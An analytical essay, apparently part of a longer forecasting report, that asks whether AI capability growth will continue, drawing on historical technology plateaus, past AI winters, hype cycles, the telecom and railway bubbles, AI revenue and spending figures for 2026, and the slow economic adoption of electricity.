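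Some technologies have advanced in enormous jumps. The research group AI Impacts looked for such jumps because their frequency could serve as a baseline for sudden progress in AI (*Discontinuous progress investigation*). It measured each jump by the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to get as far. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that across 37 trends, ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. AI Impacts (2015) lists several jumps in the altitude record, including the German Paris gun of 1918, whose shells rose 42 kilometres and put the record 227 years ahead of its trend. According to *AI Impacts*, a forum collection of the group's work, the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858 brought 2,085 years of progress in sending short messages. That cable failed within weeks, and a lasting connection was not made until 1866.

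These figures probably overstate how common jumps are, since AI Impacts went looking for them and some of its trends cover centuries. Jumps are also measured in years of progress at the old rate, so they look larger when that rate was slow. Ships had crossed the Atlantic only a little faster each decade, so almost any electrical signal would have counted as a jump of centuries. If a time horizon doubles every four months, a jump of one century would require 300 doublings at once. A sudden tenfold rise would surprise researchers but count as a jump of only 13 months.

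### Two speeds that stopped rising

Intel's 8086 processor of 1978 ran at 5 million cycles a second, and the company's fastest chip of 2004 ran at 3.8 billion, so speed doubled every 2.7 years on average. The fastest desktop chips of 2024 ran at about 6 billion cycles a second (6 gigahertz), compared with the roughly 600 billion they would have reached if that rate had continued.

Heat stopped the rise in chips' clock speeds. The power a chip uses grows in proportion to its clock speed and to the square of its voltage. As engineers made transistors smaller, they could also lower the voltage, so chips ran faster without producing more heat per square millimetre. By the early 2000s, transistors had become so small that current leaked through them even when they were switched off. Lowering the voltage further made the leak worse, so engineers could no longer increase speed without producing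 more heat.

Muehlhauser and Rieber, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, show that processor clock speed stopped growing exponentially in 2004. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing, and manufacturers used the additional transistors to put several processors on one chip. Computations per dollar also continued to rise exponentially, but to benefit, programmers had to divide a program's work among several processors, and some tasks do not divide well.

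Engineers foresaw the heat problem. In 2001 Patrick Gelsinger of Intel warned that, on existing trends, chips would give off as much heat per unit of area as a nuclear reactor within a few years. Yet the chip industry's 2002 roadmap projected fast growth in clock speed up to 2016, and actual speeds fell far short. Clock speed had grown at a steady rate until the growth stopped, so anyone who looked only at the trend would have had no warning.

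Other measures of computing slowed for different reasons and at different speeds. Manufacturers of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, quadrupled chip capacity every three years for two decades. From 1998 they doubled it only every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 they doubled it only once. The cost of hard-drive storage fell exponentially for about 30 years until floods in Thailand destroyed factories in October 2011. Prices rose, then stayed fairly flat for some time after the shortage. Muehlhauser and Rieber note that some companies had planned their services around exponentially falling storage costs and struggled when costs stopped falling.

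Passenger aircraft stopped getting faster although engineers knew how to build faster ones. The Douglas DC-3, which entered service in 1936, cruised at about 330 kilometres an hour, and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at about 970. Had speeds kept growing at that rate, airliners would now fly at around 27,000 kilometres an hour, close to the speed of a satellite in low orbit. Most long-haul jets now cruise at about 900, slightly slower than the 707 at its fastest.

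Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but only 14 of the aircraft entered airline service. Air resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound, and Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747. Its sonic boom also made it unwelcome over land. The United States Congress ended funding for an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and regulators banned civil supersonic flights over the country in 1973. Most passengers preferred lower fares to faster flights, and manufacturers worked on cost, range and safety instead of speed.

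People in the 1960s understood the physics of supersonic flight but misjudged its economics. Airlines took options on dozens of Concordes, and Boeing designed the 747 so that it could carry freight once supersonic jets had taken its passengers. Aircraft speeds levelled off because few customers would pay the price of going faster, whereas clock speeds reached a physical limit that money could not remove. A limit set by price is harder to predict because it also depends on fuel prices, rival products and politics. High costs could similarly restrain AI, even if larger training runs still made models more capable.

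### Solar power and the forecasts of a plateau

A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013. Adjusted for inflation, the cost fell by a factor of about 2,330. Farmer and Lafond estimate that it has fallen by an average of about 10 per cent a year since 1980, but prices rose in the mid-2000s because materials became scarce. The data that Nagy and colleagues used ended in 2009, before it was clear that the rise was temporary. Their central forecast, based on the trend line, was still that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030. The expected error was a factor of two for 2020 and more than five for 2030.

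Throughout the 2010s, the International Energy Agency's main scenarios repeatedly had solar installations levelling off near the yearly rate at the time. Yearly installations instead grew from under 20 gigawatts in 2010 to more than 400 in 2023. Even the agency's optimistic scenario, which Farmer and Lafond discuss, had solar panels supplying only 16 per cent of the world's electricity in 2050.

Public support sustained this growth at first. Germany and other countries guaranteed high prices for solar electricity, which created demand before panels could compete, and Chinese manufacturers then built factories on a huge scale. Panels are small, identical units, so a factory can improve its process with every batch and a customer can buy one or a million. As panels became cheaper, more people bought them without subsidies, and making more panels lowered costs again. Wright's law describes this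 feedback, which did not depend on any single breakthrough.

The price trend gave people at the time good reason to expect further falls. For 2024, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a central price of 27 cents a watt in 2013 dollars, with a 95 per cent range from 6 cents to $1.28. Modules sold for roughly 10 cents in 2024 dollars, well below the central forecast but inside the range. The agency was wrong to expect a plateau, but simply extending the growth of solar output would also have given a poor forecast. Farmer and Lafond calculated that solar could supply 20 per cent of the world's energy consumption by 2027 if its growth continued. In 2024 it supplied only about 7 per cent of electricity, which is itself a minority of the energy people use. They had warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend.

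Nuclear power began commercially in 1956, around the time solar cells found their first practical use, but its costs rose while solar's fell. The cost of nuclear electricity in the United States generally rose by a factor of two or three, and for several decades expert forecasts of it were too low by a factor of about three. Nuclear plants are large projects, mostly assembled on site under safety rules that became stricter, so builders had less repetition to learn from. A forecaster in 1960 might reasonably have expected nuclear power to become cheaper than solar.

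### When AI itself stalled

AI research has already gone through two periods when funding and confidence collapsed, which researchers call AI winters. In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers wrote programs that proved theorems and solved puzzles by searching through possible steps. Some predicted machines with general human abilities within a generation. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council and concluded that researchers had not delivered what they promised. Britain cut most of its support for AI research, and the main military funder in the United States reduced its AI spending in the early 1970s.

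Lighthill's central objection was the "combinatorial explosion". A program with 30 options at each step has to examine 27,000 sequences to look three steps ahead, but about 590 trillion to look ten ahead. Methods that worked on toy problems therefore failed on realistic ones, and no computer of the time was fast enough to compensate.

Artificial intelligence recovered in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied hundreds or thousands of rules written by specialists. Companies bought special computers to run them. The systems were expensive to maintain, because every change in the business could require new rules, and they failed badly on cases the rules did not cover. The market for the special computers collapsed in 1987, when ordinary workstations could do the same work for less. American military funding fell again, and Japan's ten-year Fifth Generation project ended in 1992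 without reaching its most ambitious goals.

Funding and expectations fell much more than capability did. Chess programs kept improving through the second winter, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. In 1986, just before the market collapsed, researchers published an influential account of how to train neural networks with several layers, the method that later revived the field. Such networks began to win major image-recognition contests only around 2012, after computers had become thousands of times faster and the internet had supplied millions of labelled pictures.

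Some contemporaries recognised that the AI methods of the day had serious limits, and others could have. Lighthill was right about search, and many users of expert systems found that the rules were expensive to maintain. But they could not have known from this how long the stall would last. A sceptic in 1973 or 1990 would have been largely right to predict disappointing results over the next ten years, but wrong to conclude that machines would never recognise faces or translate well. The pattern of promise, investment and disappointment also resembles the railway and internet booms, in which investors lost heavily on technologies that survived.

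### When one method replaces another

Clock speed leveled off while computations per dollar kept growing. Clock speed is tied to a particular way of building processors, whereas computations per dollar is a general measure of what buyers get. A general measure can keep growing even though each method behind it levels off, as long as new methods arrive in time. The invented series below show three methods, each following its own S-curve with a ceiling ten times as high as the one before.

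| Year | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A (ceiling 10) | 0.8 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Method B (ceiling 100) | 0.1 | 0.7 | 8 | 50 | 92 | 99 | 100 |
| Method C (ceiling 1,000) | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 7 | 76 | 500 | 924 |
| Best available | 0.8 | 5 | 9 | 50 | 92 | 500 | 924 |

The bottom row rises about tenfold every decade, although each method is the best available for only about ten years. In year 10, method A has almost stopped improving and method B is still slightly worse. An observer could easily think that growth had ended, as it would have without method B.

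Technologies that eventually replace older ones often look unpromising early on. Sood and colleagues report that liquid-crystal monitors first overtook cathode-ray tubes in screen resolution in 1996, fell behind again, and took the lead for good in 2001. Sony kept investing in cathode-ray tubes and later had to form a joint venture with Samsung to make liquid-crystal screens. Inkjet printers had the lowest resolution of any printing technology when they appeared, but came to dominate the market through many small improvements.

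If successor technologies arrive at regular intervals, with ceilings that rise by the same factor, overall growth is roughly exponential. If they arrive at ever shorter intervals, it is superexponential. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* examined computing hardware over long periods and found that all the relevant measures appeared to have grown superexponentially. It tested several formulas, some of which reach infinity at a finite date, but could not distinguish between them from the data. A speed-up across several generations of machines therefore does not show that an explosion is coming.

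A successor technology may arrive late, or no one may pay for it. Neural networks took about 25 years to succeed where expert systems had failed. Supersonic flight was a working successor to the ordinary jet, but passengers and governments rejected it. In the two-curve model of Ge, Bastani and Bastani, growth would also need another method once reasoning levelled off. Past successors are only moderate evidence that one would be ready.

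### How the choice of comparison changes the answer

A base rate is the share of comparable past cases that ended in a given way, so it depends on which cases are considered comparable. Philosophers and forecasters call this the reference class problem. None of these studies directly counts how often progress in a technology continues for another decade, but each contains a rough substitute.

| Reference class | What counts as continuing | Share |
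|---|---|---|
| All technologies, Farmer and Lafond | Cost fell significantly over the record | 53 of 66 (80%) |
| The same without chemicals | Cost fell significantly over the record | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Hardware only | Cost fell significantly over the record | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| Energy only | Cost fell significantly over the record | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| All technologies, Sood and colleagues | Average wait for an improvement is under ten years | 21 of 25 (84%) |
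| Lighting only | Average wait for an improvement is under ten years | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Computing measures, Muehlhauser and Rieber | Exponential pace continued | 2 of 6 (33%) |

AI runs on computer chips, so hardware is a reasonable reference class, and it gives 100 per cent. AI also increasingly depends on power supplies, building permits and very large plants, as the energy industry does, so energy is a reasonable class too, and it gives 40 per cent. The data cannot show which class is better. The classes also contain only four and ten cases, too few for an exact percentage.

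A larger class of technologies does not solve the problem. The 80 per cent figure is less solid than a sample of 66 technologies suggests, because 43 of them are chemicals and related materials, and much of the chemical data comes from a business book published in 1972. The figure therefore largely describes the chemical industry in the decades before the first oil crisis. All the samples also favour technologies that lasted, since nobody compiles a long price record for a product that disappeared after three years.

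The meaning of "continued" matters as much as the class. Hardware scores four out of four if any significant fall in cost counts, but only two of the six computing measures that Muehlhauser and Rieber examined, transistors per chip and computations per dollar, kept up their exponential pace. They chose those six as examples, so the share is not a proper estimate. Still, the contrast suggests that a forecaster should be much more confident that AI will keep improving than that it will keep improving at today's rate. A four-in-five chance of some further improvement over ten years is a reasonable starting point before looking at any evidence about AI itself. These studies don't support a comparable figure for improvement at the present pace. If it doubled every four months, a 16-hour time horizon would grow in ten years to more than eight million years of one person's work, and the measure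 would become meaningless long before then.

AI also lies outside the range of the historical data. The fastest-improving technology in Farmer and Lafond's sample was DNA sequencing, whose cost halved about every ten months. They found that faster-improving technologies had larger yearly shocks, roughly in line with their rate of improvement. Their data measure costs rather than time horizons, and nobody knows whether the relation holds at AI's speed. If it did, a time horizon that grew eightfold in a typical year would have shocks that multiplied or divided that growth by about five, so a single year of threefold or thirtyfold growth would not show that the trend had changed.

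## Investment surges and cycles of expectation

During the AI winters, funding and confidence fell much further than capability did. Many investors now fear another collapse, and those in a December 2025 Bank of America poll named an AI bubble as the biggest "tail risk", an unlikely event with severe consequences (Fortune, 2026). If AI shares crash, many people will conclude that the technology has stalled. Earlier booms offer some evidence on whether they would be right.

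### The hype cycle and its record

The best-known account of such swings is the hype cycle, a graph of expectations over time that the consulting firm Gartner introduced in 1995. In Gartner's description, the curve begins with an "innovation trigger", such as a breakthrough or product launch, that gets people talking. Expectations climb to a "peak of inflated expectations", when more people use the technology but there is still more hype than proof. They then fall into a "trough of disillusionment" as early adopters report poor performance and low returns. On the "slope of enlightenment", users work out what the technology is good for, and on the "plateau of productivity" it becomes an ordinary tool. The plateau refers to expectations and use, so a technology can reach it while its capability is still rising.

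Every year Gartner places dozens of technologies on its hype cycle curve. According to Prospect, the 2024 chart showed generative AI entering the trough of disillusionment, two to five years from the final plateau, while autonomous agents were still climbing towards the peak.

The Economist tracked the technologies in Gartner's hype cycle over time and estimated that perhaps a fifth go from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread use. It also estimated that six in ten of those that fall into a slump never recover. If both estimates describe the same set of technologies, about 50 of every 100 fall into a slump and 20 of those recover. Many other technologies spread widely without a slump.

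The investor Michael Mullany had reached a similar conclusion after studying every chart of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016. The blog post *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation* quotes him as writing that the typical technology does not follow the curve, and that people believe it does because they misremember how technologies arrived. Gerard gives the example of smartphones, which appeared on the slope of enlightenment in 2006 without having been at the peak. Other technologies disappear from one chart to the next.

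Academic studies have also found problems with Gartner's hype cycle model. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the pattern in Gartner's own reports and found inconsistencies. Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity, which developed very differently. Internet calls became routine within a few years. Gene therapy took nearly two decades to recover from the death of a trial participant in 1999, and high-temperature superconductors are still a specialist product forty years after their discovery.

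These tests partly measure the judgement of Gartner's analysts, who decide where each technology belongs and when to rename or drop it. A technology missing from the curve may have failed or become too ordinary to list. The one-in-five figure is therefore rough, but it is low enough to show that the curve can't be used for forecasting. A technology in the trough is not guaranteed to recover. Being in the trough is also no evidence about capability, since METR's time horizons kept growing while generative AI was supposedly there.

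### The internet traffic that doubled every 100 days

Investors can also lose fortunes on a technology that is growing exponentially if they get the rate wrong. In the late 1990s, telecommunications executives, officials and journalists commonly said that internet traffic doubled every three or four months. In *Internet growth*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that traffic on the main American networks was doubling about once a year. Mauch (2010) quotes a message in which Odlyzko cites an April 1998 US Department of Commerce paper that gave the doubling time as 100 days and attributed the figure to UUNET, one of the largest internet carriers.

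The claim had briefly been true. Traffic grew about a hundredfold in 1995 and 1996, then went back to doubling yearly, as it had in the early 1990s. Two years at the old rate would have brought a fourfold rise, so traffic ended up about 25 times as high as the earlier trend would have taken it. People mistook this one-time jump for a new growth rate.

Simple arithmetic should have exposed the mistake. Doubling every three months means growing 16-fold a year, or almost 17 million-fold between the end of 1994 and the end of 2000. Odlyzko calculated that each of 500 million users would then have needed about 1.5 million bits per second around the clock, while most had modems that could send at most 28,000. But hard data were scarce because the National Science Foundation measured traffic only until the end of 1994, when it stopped funding the main network, and most of the private carriers that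 took over kept their figures private.

The Swiss academic network SWITCH did share its data. Traffic on its link from the United States grew by a steady 88 per cent a year for almost five years. When SWITCH tripled the link's capacity at the end of 1998, traffic briefly grew a little faster and then returned to its usual pace, so a shortage of capacity had not been holding back much demand.

Odlyzko describes a second error in *What caused the telecom crash*. Companies applied the internet's supposed growth rate to the whole long-distance network, although the internet used only a tenth of it. The table extends his figures for 1997 over four years.

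| Use | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Yearly growth | Bandwidth at end of 2001 (1997 total = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice calls | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Private data lines | 45% | 40% | 173 |
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Total | 100% | – | 399 |

The result matches his estimate that demand grew about fourfold. Over the same four years, companies expanded the network's fibre mileage fivefold, and better equipment let each fibre carry about 100 times as much, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold. People mistakenly believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. At that rate, total demand would have risen about 2,500-fold, more than even this network could have carried, so the building plans made sense given that belief.

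In a later message, Odlyzko notes that Global Crossing, which laid undersea cables, had correctly assumed that traffic would double each year. Rivals that expected far faster growth built competing cables, and Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002. Traffic and total revenue from telecommunications services kept growing. The crash hit equipment suppliers hardest.

The four-month doubling in AI capability is much better supported than the traffic claim was, because METR publishes its method and results. But it has lasted only about three years. Investors also depend on demand for AI, which need not grow as fast as capability.

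### How often steep rises end in a crash

The economist Eugene Fama has argued that nobody can reliably identify a bubble before it bursts. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) tested this on American industries from 1928 to 2012. It looked for industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years and had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. It defined a crash as a fall of at least 40 per cent from any point in the following two years. Of the 40 steep rises it found, 21 ended in a crash, whereas the chance of a crash over any two years was 14 per cent.

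| Minimum two-year gain, in itself and relative to the market | 50% | 75% | 100% | 125% | 150% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US industries: number of rises | 168 | 77 | 40 | 21 | 15 |
| US industries: share that crashed | 20% | 36% | 53% | 76% | 80% |
| Other countries: number of rises | 237 | 153 | 107 | 74 | 51 |
| Other countries: share that crashed | 36% | 42% | 50% | 53% | 67% |

Fama was still partly right. After a 100 per cent rise, American industries returned an average of 7 per cent over the next year and zero over two years, about the same as the market. The two-year average combines industries that crashed, which lost 42 per cent, with the rest, which gained 46 per cent.

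Crashes were harder to time than to expect. After the price rise met the researchers' threshold, prices in the industries that later crashed rose by another 30 per cent on average and peaked about six months later. The investor Jeremy Grantham warned about technology shares in the late 1990s, and his firm's assets shrank by about a third before he was proved right (Advisor Perspectives, 2026).

Greenwood and colleagues also found that crashes were more likely when the price rise had accelerated, volatility had increased, companies had issued many new shares and younger firms' shares had risen most. Fast sales growth did not distinguish the American industries that crashed from those that kept rising, so booming revenue at AI companies is weak evidence against a coming crash.

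The forty cases are a small sample, and they are not independent. Eight of the 21 crashes followed the booms of the late 1920s and the late 1990s. In *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026) added data up to 2024 and tested a separate set of industries from 1871 to 1938. They also found flat average returns after steep rises, but concluded that booms mainly predict volatility, which makes both large gains and large losses more likely.

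One study calls a boom a "bubble" only if its gains later disappear completely, and such cases are rare. Monthly records of the whole American market contain 394 overlapping three-year periods in which prices rose by at least half. Within five years, prices had risen by another half after 144 of them and had lost the entire gain after 50. The definitions explain much of the difference between this study and Greenwood's. Shares that double and then fall by 40 per cent have crashed by Greenwood's definition, but they are still worth 20 per cent more than at the start.

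Whether these odds apply to AI depends on which shares count as AI and when the two years begin. An AI industry that had doubled relative to the market in two years would face roughly even odds of a crash, while one that had gained 50% would face odds closer to one in five. In August 2026 the S&P 500 index was heading for its fourth consecutive year of double-digit gains, which The Irish Times' *Is it time to hedge your bets?* (2026) says has happened only three times since 1928. But by 16 October the index was priced at only 19 times the profits expected over the next year, according to figures in CEIBS's *AI Bubble*. John Higgins, an economist at Capital Economics, thinks the bubble in AI shares had already burst by March, as Rogelberg (2026) reports. He judges by valuations, which can fall without a crash if profits grow faster than prices.

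### Ruined investors, useful railways

Britain's railway mania of the 1840s is a classic case of investors losing heavily on a technology that succeeded. Railway shares roughly doubled between early 1843 and the summer of 1845, then lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850. In 1846, Parliament passed more than 260 acts for new lines.

Much of the harm came from the way railway companies sold their shares. A buyer paid a small deposit, often a tenth of the price, and owed the rest whenever the company needed money for construction. Companies made many of these demands in 1846 and 1847, after prices had fallen, so families had to keep paying for shares that were losing value. Promoters abandoned about a third of the authorised lines. Yet the network grew from about 2,000 miles in 1844 to more than 6,000 in 1850, and passengers and freight filled the new lines over the following decades.

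In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez explains why a technology can succeed even when its investors lose money. She describes five technological revolutions since the 1770s, each with an installation period and a deployment period. During installation, financiers chase quick gains and pay for far more infrastructure than customers yet need, and a crash usually follows. During deployment, established businesses learn to use the infrastructure, often after buying it cheaply, and governments adapt their rules to it. Because there are too many railways or cables, competition keeps prices low, which hurts shareholders but helps the technology spread.

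Perez's scheme rests on only five cases, and she could choose the turning points with hindsight. It may also fit AI less well than railways. Track and optical fibre last for decades, while companies usually write off AI chips within about six years because newer ones do the same work more cheaply. A crash would leave behind buildings, power connections and trained models, but much of the equipment would soon be out of date.

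A bubble does not ruin everyone who invests in it. Cambridge Judge Business School summarises a UBS report in which technology shares returned 14.1 per cent a year over the past 29 years, compared with 10 per cent for the American market. At those rates, $1,000 grew to about $46,000 in technology and $16,000 in the market, despite the crash of 2000. But returns depend heavily on the starting date. Someone who bought the Nasdaq index at its peak in March 2000 waited 15 years for it to recover.

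### From a scaling wall to alarm

Expectations about AI have swung several times since 2024. In November of that year, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that larger training runs were improving models at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic less than the companies had hoped. Commentators wrote that AI had hit a "scaling wall". The reports seem to have been broadly right about this method. In February 2025 OpenAI released the model they had covered, under the name GPT-4.5, and it made little impression. But the company had already begun training reasoning models, which produced most of the next year's progress.

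GPT-5 brought the next disappointment, in August 2025. Many users had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 but found only a modest improvement on the models they already had. They had some reason to feel that progress had slowed, because on the tasks METR used then, the length of task that models could handle had grown since o3 at only about the long-run rate, doubling every seven months. But OpenAI had released several better models since GPT-4, so users had already seen much of the gain. GPT-5 could handle tasks about 45 times as long as those GPT-4 could. That winter, some forecasters moved their predicted dates later.

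| Date | Common reaction | Leading time horizon | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2024 | AI has hit a scaling wall | 40 minutes (o1) | 3 hours by August 2025 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 shows a plateau | 3 hours (GPT-5) | 12 hours by February 2026 |
| September–November 2026 | AI is speeding up its own development | At least 16 hours (Mythos Preview, measured in spring) | Too early to tell |

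The ECI shows the same trend without relying on METR's tasks. In Epoch AI's figures, the best score rose from 142 with o1 to 150 with GPT-5, and reached 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Progress therefore sped up in the year after the disappointment over GPT-5, from about 12 points a year to about 16. Both measures are based on tests, so Naam's objection that everyday work has improved more slowly applies to both.

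Two mistaken announcements of a plateau do not prove that the alarm of 2026 was correct. Public reaction depended heavily on how the latest product compared with people's hopes. An impressive model or a frightening incident can distort judgement, just as a disappointing launch can.

### Revenue, spending and valuations in late 2026

AI companies' revenue has grown extremely fast, but most of the figures are unaudited. OpenAI's finance chief said the company's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. In August 2026 The Business Times put it at more than $40 billion, and on 29 September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. Such a rise in under seven weeks would be unusually fast even for this industry, and the two reports may have counted different things. Reuters, citing a single source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue exceeded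 $65 billion by the end of July.

Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a fast-growing company it is higher than the revenue in its accounts. If OpenAI's figure rose at a steady percentage rate from $20 billion at the start of January to $70 billion at the end of September, the company took in only about $30 billion during those nine months. These figures don't show whether either company makes a profit. Anthropic's planned share sale should help show whether it does, because companies that list in the United States have to publish audited accounts.

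Suppliers' figures are firmer. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter to 26 July, 106 per cent more than a year earlier. It files quarterly results with regulators and faces penalties for misstating them, although auditors check only its annual accounts in full. Its customers are still raising their budgets. Since the $725 billion total for the four largest spenders was calculated, Amazon has raised its plan for 2026 to about $220 billion and Alphabet has raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion.

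The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, about $135 billion, is less than a fifth of that $725 billion. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the equipment lasts for years and also serves other customers. Spread over five years, the spending would be about $145 billion a year, excluding electricity and staff, or roughly the two companies' current revenue. But the four plan to spend heavily again next year, so revenue has to keep growing quickly to justify the investment. Some of the revenue may also depend on the boom itself. Critics cited in *AI bubble*, an encyclopedia article, argue that AI companies inflate one another's value through a circular flow of investments.

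In September OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Reuters. That valuation, up from $852 billion in March, was 20 times its reported annualised revenue. If investors eventually valued OpenAI at 25 times its profits, and it kept a quarter of its revenue as profit, it would need about $224 billion in annual revenue to justify the valuation, roughly three times the reported figure. It might reach that by selling systems only a little better than today's to many more customers, but it could fall short even with much better systems if competitors forced prices down.

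Professional investors disagree about how to interpret the investment surge. In June, JPMorgan's analysts raised their year-end target for the S&P 500 because of strong profits. In the same week, they warned of a high probability of a "flash crash" in popular speculative shares (Fortune, 2026).

### What a market fall would mean for capability

Share prices reflect expected profits, interest rates and investors' appetite for risk, so they can fall sharply without any change in what AI can do. They can even fall because AI has improved. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that matched models that had cost far more to develop. Nvidia lost 17 per cent of its value in a day, about $600 billion, because investors feared that companies would need fewer chips. CEIBS's *Is the stock market really in an "AI bubble"?* distinguishes between investors paying too much for AI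 shares and companies building too many data centres. Either can happen without the other, and neither requires models to have stopped improving.

A crash would still be some evidence of a plateau, because a plateau would make a crash more likely. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance that capability is levelling off, and puts the chance of a crash within two years at 90 per cent if it is and 50 per cent if it isn't, the latter being near the base rate for an industry whose shares have doubled. A crash should then raise the forecaster's estimate of the chance of a plateau from 20 to 31 per cent. The reason for the crash would usually be more informative than its size. A fall in prices after several companies had spent far more on training and got no better results would be much stronger evidence of a plateau than a fall caused by higher interest rates.

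A crash could also slow progress that had been continuing until then, because AI companies depend on outside money for the larger training runs that produce much of it. Companies would keep using the chips they already had and finish some of the data centres under construction, so capability scores could keep rising for a year or more after a crash before the lack of money slowed the gains.

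## How slowly technologies are adopted and how people adjust

Even when investment continues and a new technology keeps improving, it changes the economy only as fast as people reorganise their work around it. Economists most often cite the example of electricity. Thomas Edison introduced central power stations in the early 1880s, but American factories did not become much more productive until the 1920s.

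### Factories that had to be rebuilt

The economic historian Paul David told this story in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why productivity in his own time was growing slowly even though companies were buying huge numbers of computers. The economist Robert Solow had joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

A steam-age factory ran on one large engine, which turned shafts and belts throughout the building. Owners had to put certain machines close to the engine, regardless of the order of the work. According to History News Network's summary of David's account, many owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else, and productivity barely improved. Others gave each group of machines its own motor but kept the shafts and belts, which added equipment without improving the layout.

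The large gains from electric power in factories came when every machine had its own motor. Owners could then build single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. Workers who controlled their own machines needed more training and different contracts. Electric drive also saved energy, but Devine (1983) concluded in *From Shafts to Wires* that getting more output from the same labour and equipment mattered more.

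David (2000) reports in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that electric motors supplied about 5 per cent of mechanical power in American manufacturing in 1899 and 11 per cent in 1904, and passed half only in the 1920s. Manufacturing productivity surged between 1919 and 1929, most strongly in industries where individual motors had spread. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) notes that the census records of individual factories no longer exist, so this evidence compares industries. Other changes of the 1920s may therefore account for some of the surge.

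Part of the delay is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a new method cuts the cost of production by a fraction c, and a share s of all production uses it. Average cost is then 1 − cs, and productivity grows at the rate

growth rate = c·s′ / (1 − cs)

Here s′ is the speed at which the share rises. If the share follows an S-curve, s′ is highest when half of production has switched. The denominator is still shrinking then, so productivity growth peaks slightly later, when 54 per cent of production has switched if the method saves 30 per cent of costs. Early on, use can double with almost no visible result, because going from 1 to 2 per cent of production lowers average cost by only 0.3 per cent.

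Electricity was getting cheaper long before factory productivity surged. Its real price fell by 1.3 per cent a year from 1892 to 1902, 6.8 per cent a year over the next decade and 10 per cent a year from 1912 to 1920. Anyone who judged electricity's progress by factory productivity in 1915 would have thought it had stalled.

David argued only that it was too early in 1990 to write off the computer, not that every slow start leads to a surge. He blamed some of the disappointment on "technological presbyopia", or long-sightedness, in which enthusiasts see the distant future clearly but miss the obstacles just ahead. When the results come late, other people dismiss the technology as hype.

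### Investment that the statistics miss

Redesigning a business costs money before it brings any in, and national accounts leave out much of that spending. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that this omission makes productivity growth look too low when a major technology is new and too high later.

A hypothetical firm with a fixed staff and fixed equipment normally produces 100 units a year. Over three years, it diverts 16 units' worth of work to retraining people and redesigning its processes. Each part of this effort raises annual output by a quarter of the units diverted to it, starting the following year.

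| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work diverted to redesign | 0 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra output from earlier redesign | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Measured output | 100 | 96 | 93 | 99 | 104 | 104 |
| Measured productivity growth | – | −4.0% | −3.1% | +6.5% | +5.1% | 0% |

Measured productivity falls and then rises above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J. It would stay level throughout if statisticians counted the redesign as output while the firm was doing it and as capital afterwards. The firm's eventual 4 per cent increase in output is the return on an investment of 16 units.

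For a whole economy, the error in measured growth is

measured growth − true growth = h × (g_K − g_I)

Here h is hidden investment as a share of output, g_K is the growth rate of the capital stock and g_I is the growth rate of investment. If hidden investment is 3 per cent of output and grows by 40 per cent a year while capital grows by 10 per cent, official figures understate productivity growth by 0.9 percentage points. They overstate it when hidden investment grows more slowly than capital, and the error disappears when the two grow at the same rate.

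Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the hidden investment by comparing companies' stock-market values with their recorded assets. After they counted the hidden capital that goes with software and computer hardware, American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than the official figure. The effect of AI was small but growing. The method depends on share prices, so in a bubble it would count overvaluation as hidden investment.

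The J-curve also can't show that a productivity surge is coming, because a disappointing technology would produce weak productivity growth too. Strong gains at the firms that reorganised first would be better evidence.

### Four steps at different speeds

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay Narayanan and Kapoor published in April 2025 with the Knight First Amendment Institute, begins by comparing AI with electricity. It divides the path from research to social change into four steps, each with its own limit on how fast it can happen.

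Researchers first develop new methods, such as large language models. This step can be fast.

Companies have to turn AI methods into products, and a capable model may be of little use until they do. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, September 2025) reports, for example, that almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Use rose sharply when GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically.

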